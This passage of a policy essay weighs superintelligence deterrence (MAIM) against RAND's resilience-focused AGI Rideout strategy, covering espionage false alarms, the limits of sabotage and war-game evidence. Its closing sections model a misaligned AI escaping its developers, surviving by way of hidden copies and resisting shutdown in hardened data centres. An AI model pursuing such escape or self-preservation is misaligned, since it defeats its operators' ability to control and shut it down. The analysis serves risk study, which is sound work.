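Progress in AI is hard to see from outside. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, argues that counting chips and data centres isn't enough, because better algorithms can matter just as much. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American policymakers in January 2025 with a model that had needed far less money and hardware than its American competitors. Work may also be spread over many laboratories. Spying can itself cause a crisis, since a spy who can measure a rival's progress can probably also steal the technology.

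Even good spies would raise a lot of false alarms if real bids for superintelligence were rare. Suppose a rival is close to superintelligence in 5% of years. Spies detect this 90% of the time, but they also raise a false alarm in 10% of the other years. About two thirds of all alarms would then be false, so a government that sabotaged its rival at every alarm would mostly be attacking harmless projects.

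A second problem is that MAIM has no clear line that triggers action. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compares an AI project to an aggressor that advances in steps too small to justify a war. AI takes over a little more of the research each month, and no single month marks the start of recursive self-improvement. By the time the trigger is obvious, it may be too late to act. Inspections would help, but MIRI points out that the argument for them is circular, because states are supposed to get inspections by threatening sabotage but need inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

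Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't need precise lines. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyber attack without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the US power grid. This answers the demand for precision well, but it doesn't solve the problem of observation, because a rival's AIs could take over its research without anything visible happening, whereas everyone would notice if the grid went down.

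Sabotage may also do too little damage. MIRI says Stuxnet, one of the most famous cyber weapons, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. An AI project that lost 11% of its chips and couldn't replace them would take about 12% longer. Computers are even harder to destroy together when they are of different types, in many places and have different owners. Their operators can also switch them off when they notice an attack and restart from a saved copy.

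Repeated attacks would slow a project more, but they would stop it only if they destroyed work as fast as the project did it. If sabotage wipes out three months of progress every six months, a project that needs two years takes nearly four. In war games that MIRI's author saw, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI, and both kept going more slowly. He had never seen sabotage halt a project, but he had seen few games, and players' guesses about cyber weapons aren't evidence of what the weapons can do.

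Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in RAND's *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that even a believable threat of sabotage might not deter a state from pursuing superintelligence, because the state loses the same thing whether it gives up its project or has it sabotaged. Suppose success is worth 100, the project costs 5, and it has a 10% chance of escaping sabotage. Trying is worth 10 − 5 = 5 on average, and giving up is worth nothing, so the state tries. Sabotage alone deters it only if the chance of escaping is below 5%.

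If threatening the project isn't enough to deter, a rival can threaten something else as well, but that turns deterrence by denial into deterrence by punishment and makes war more likely. Rehman and colleagues also worry that a state with poor intelligence might attack too early, and they call the threat "unilateral and coercive".

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage is self-defence against a coercive bid for total dominance. They say the danger of war comes from the race for superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They also argue that MAIM is useful even against a state that won't give up. Sabotage slows the state down, protecting the project uses up money that would have gone into research, and refusing every request for inspections shows rivals what the state intends, so that they can consider "sober next steps".

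Hendrycks and Khoja are right that states would be tempted to attack each other's AI projects even if no one had written about it, and clear warnings are probably better than surprise attacks. But their reply mostly defends MAIM as a way to buy time. Deterring a state determined to continue still depends on further steps that sound a lot like war. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves say that countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting their rivals or stealing their models. A country without skilled hackers, long-range missiles or some way to deter a counterattack can't do much to sabotage a rival's AI projects.

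MIRI would move the trigger much earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of large amounts of computing power. Outsiders can observe both more easily than they can judge what a model can do. But everyone would wait longer for AI's benefits, and states would have to enforce the limit before the danger was obvious to all of them.

### RAND's alternative

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, put resilience first. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt, and to develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons as those weapons change. The strategy aims neither to win the race nor to slow it down. It aims to avoid disaster whoever is ahead. (Mueller also helped to write RAND's criticism of MAIM, so the two documents aren't independent.)

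Resilience can remove a reason for war by reducing how much a state expects to lose if its rival succeeds. Suppose a state expects to lose 100 if its rival reaches AGI first, but only 40 if it launches an attack that is certain to prevent this. It does better to attack, unless it can prepare well enough to cut the loss from 100 to 30. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* similarly suggests mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war.

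AGI Rideout and MAIM conflict on how far states should protect their AI projects. MAIM works only while these projects are vulnerable, so it discourages states from protecting them too heavily, whereas AGI Rideout recommends that the United States protect them. If both leading powers followed AGI Rideout's advice, each would have less to fear from sabotage but would also be less able to stop the other. AGI Rideout is therefore a better plan for a country that can keep fairly close to the leader than for one that is falling far behind. A small state could prepare backup power and communications, but it probably couldn't develop a countermeasure to each new weapon.

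### Deterring an AI instead of a state

North Korea's deterrent works because the United States has cities it doesn't want to lose. A misaligned AI may have no cities or population, and people may not know what it values instead. Even if they knew it valued its computing hardware, that hardware might be spread around the world, and attacking it would mean bombing other countries, which might shoot back. Fearon says he has no considered view on AIs that themselves threaten security, so his confidence in nuclear deterrence shouldn't be applied to them.

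The arithmetic that protects a state's hidden weapons could even protect an AI's hidden copies. If people had a 99% chance of finding and destroying each of 30 copies, there would be a 26% chance that at least one survived, and it might be able to make more. A state that fails to disarm a nuclear enemy may lose its largest cities, while an AI whose attack fails may lose only some of its copies and can try again if people don't find the rest. Copies of a very large system need a lot of hardware, though, which limits where they can hide.

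The physical limits on a disarming strike also apply to an AI, which would have as much trouble as a state in predicting a coin toss or rehearsing a one-off attack on hidden weapons. Those limits would help people keep their weapons, but the weapons would deter the AI only if there were a target worth striking.

MAIM carries over better, as long as the threat comes before the AI exists. It targets the governments and companies that might build a dangerous AI. They have things to lose, so the threat doesn't depend on knowing what the AI would want. Rival governments also have a common interest, because an AI that escaped its developers would threaten them too. Once such an AI had escaped, deterring its builders would be useless, leaving only the emergency measures that Vermeer found unpromising.

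Resilience doesn't depend on the attacker's values, since stores of food and backup power help no matter who caused the emergency. Protecting the AI industry carries a risk, though, because a data centre that can keep running through an enemy's attack may also keep running when its own operators want to shut it down. The operators would need an off switch that neither the enemy nor the AI could reach.
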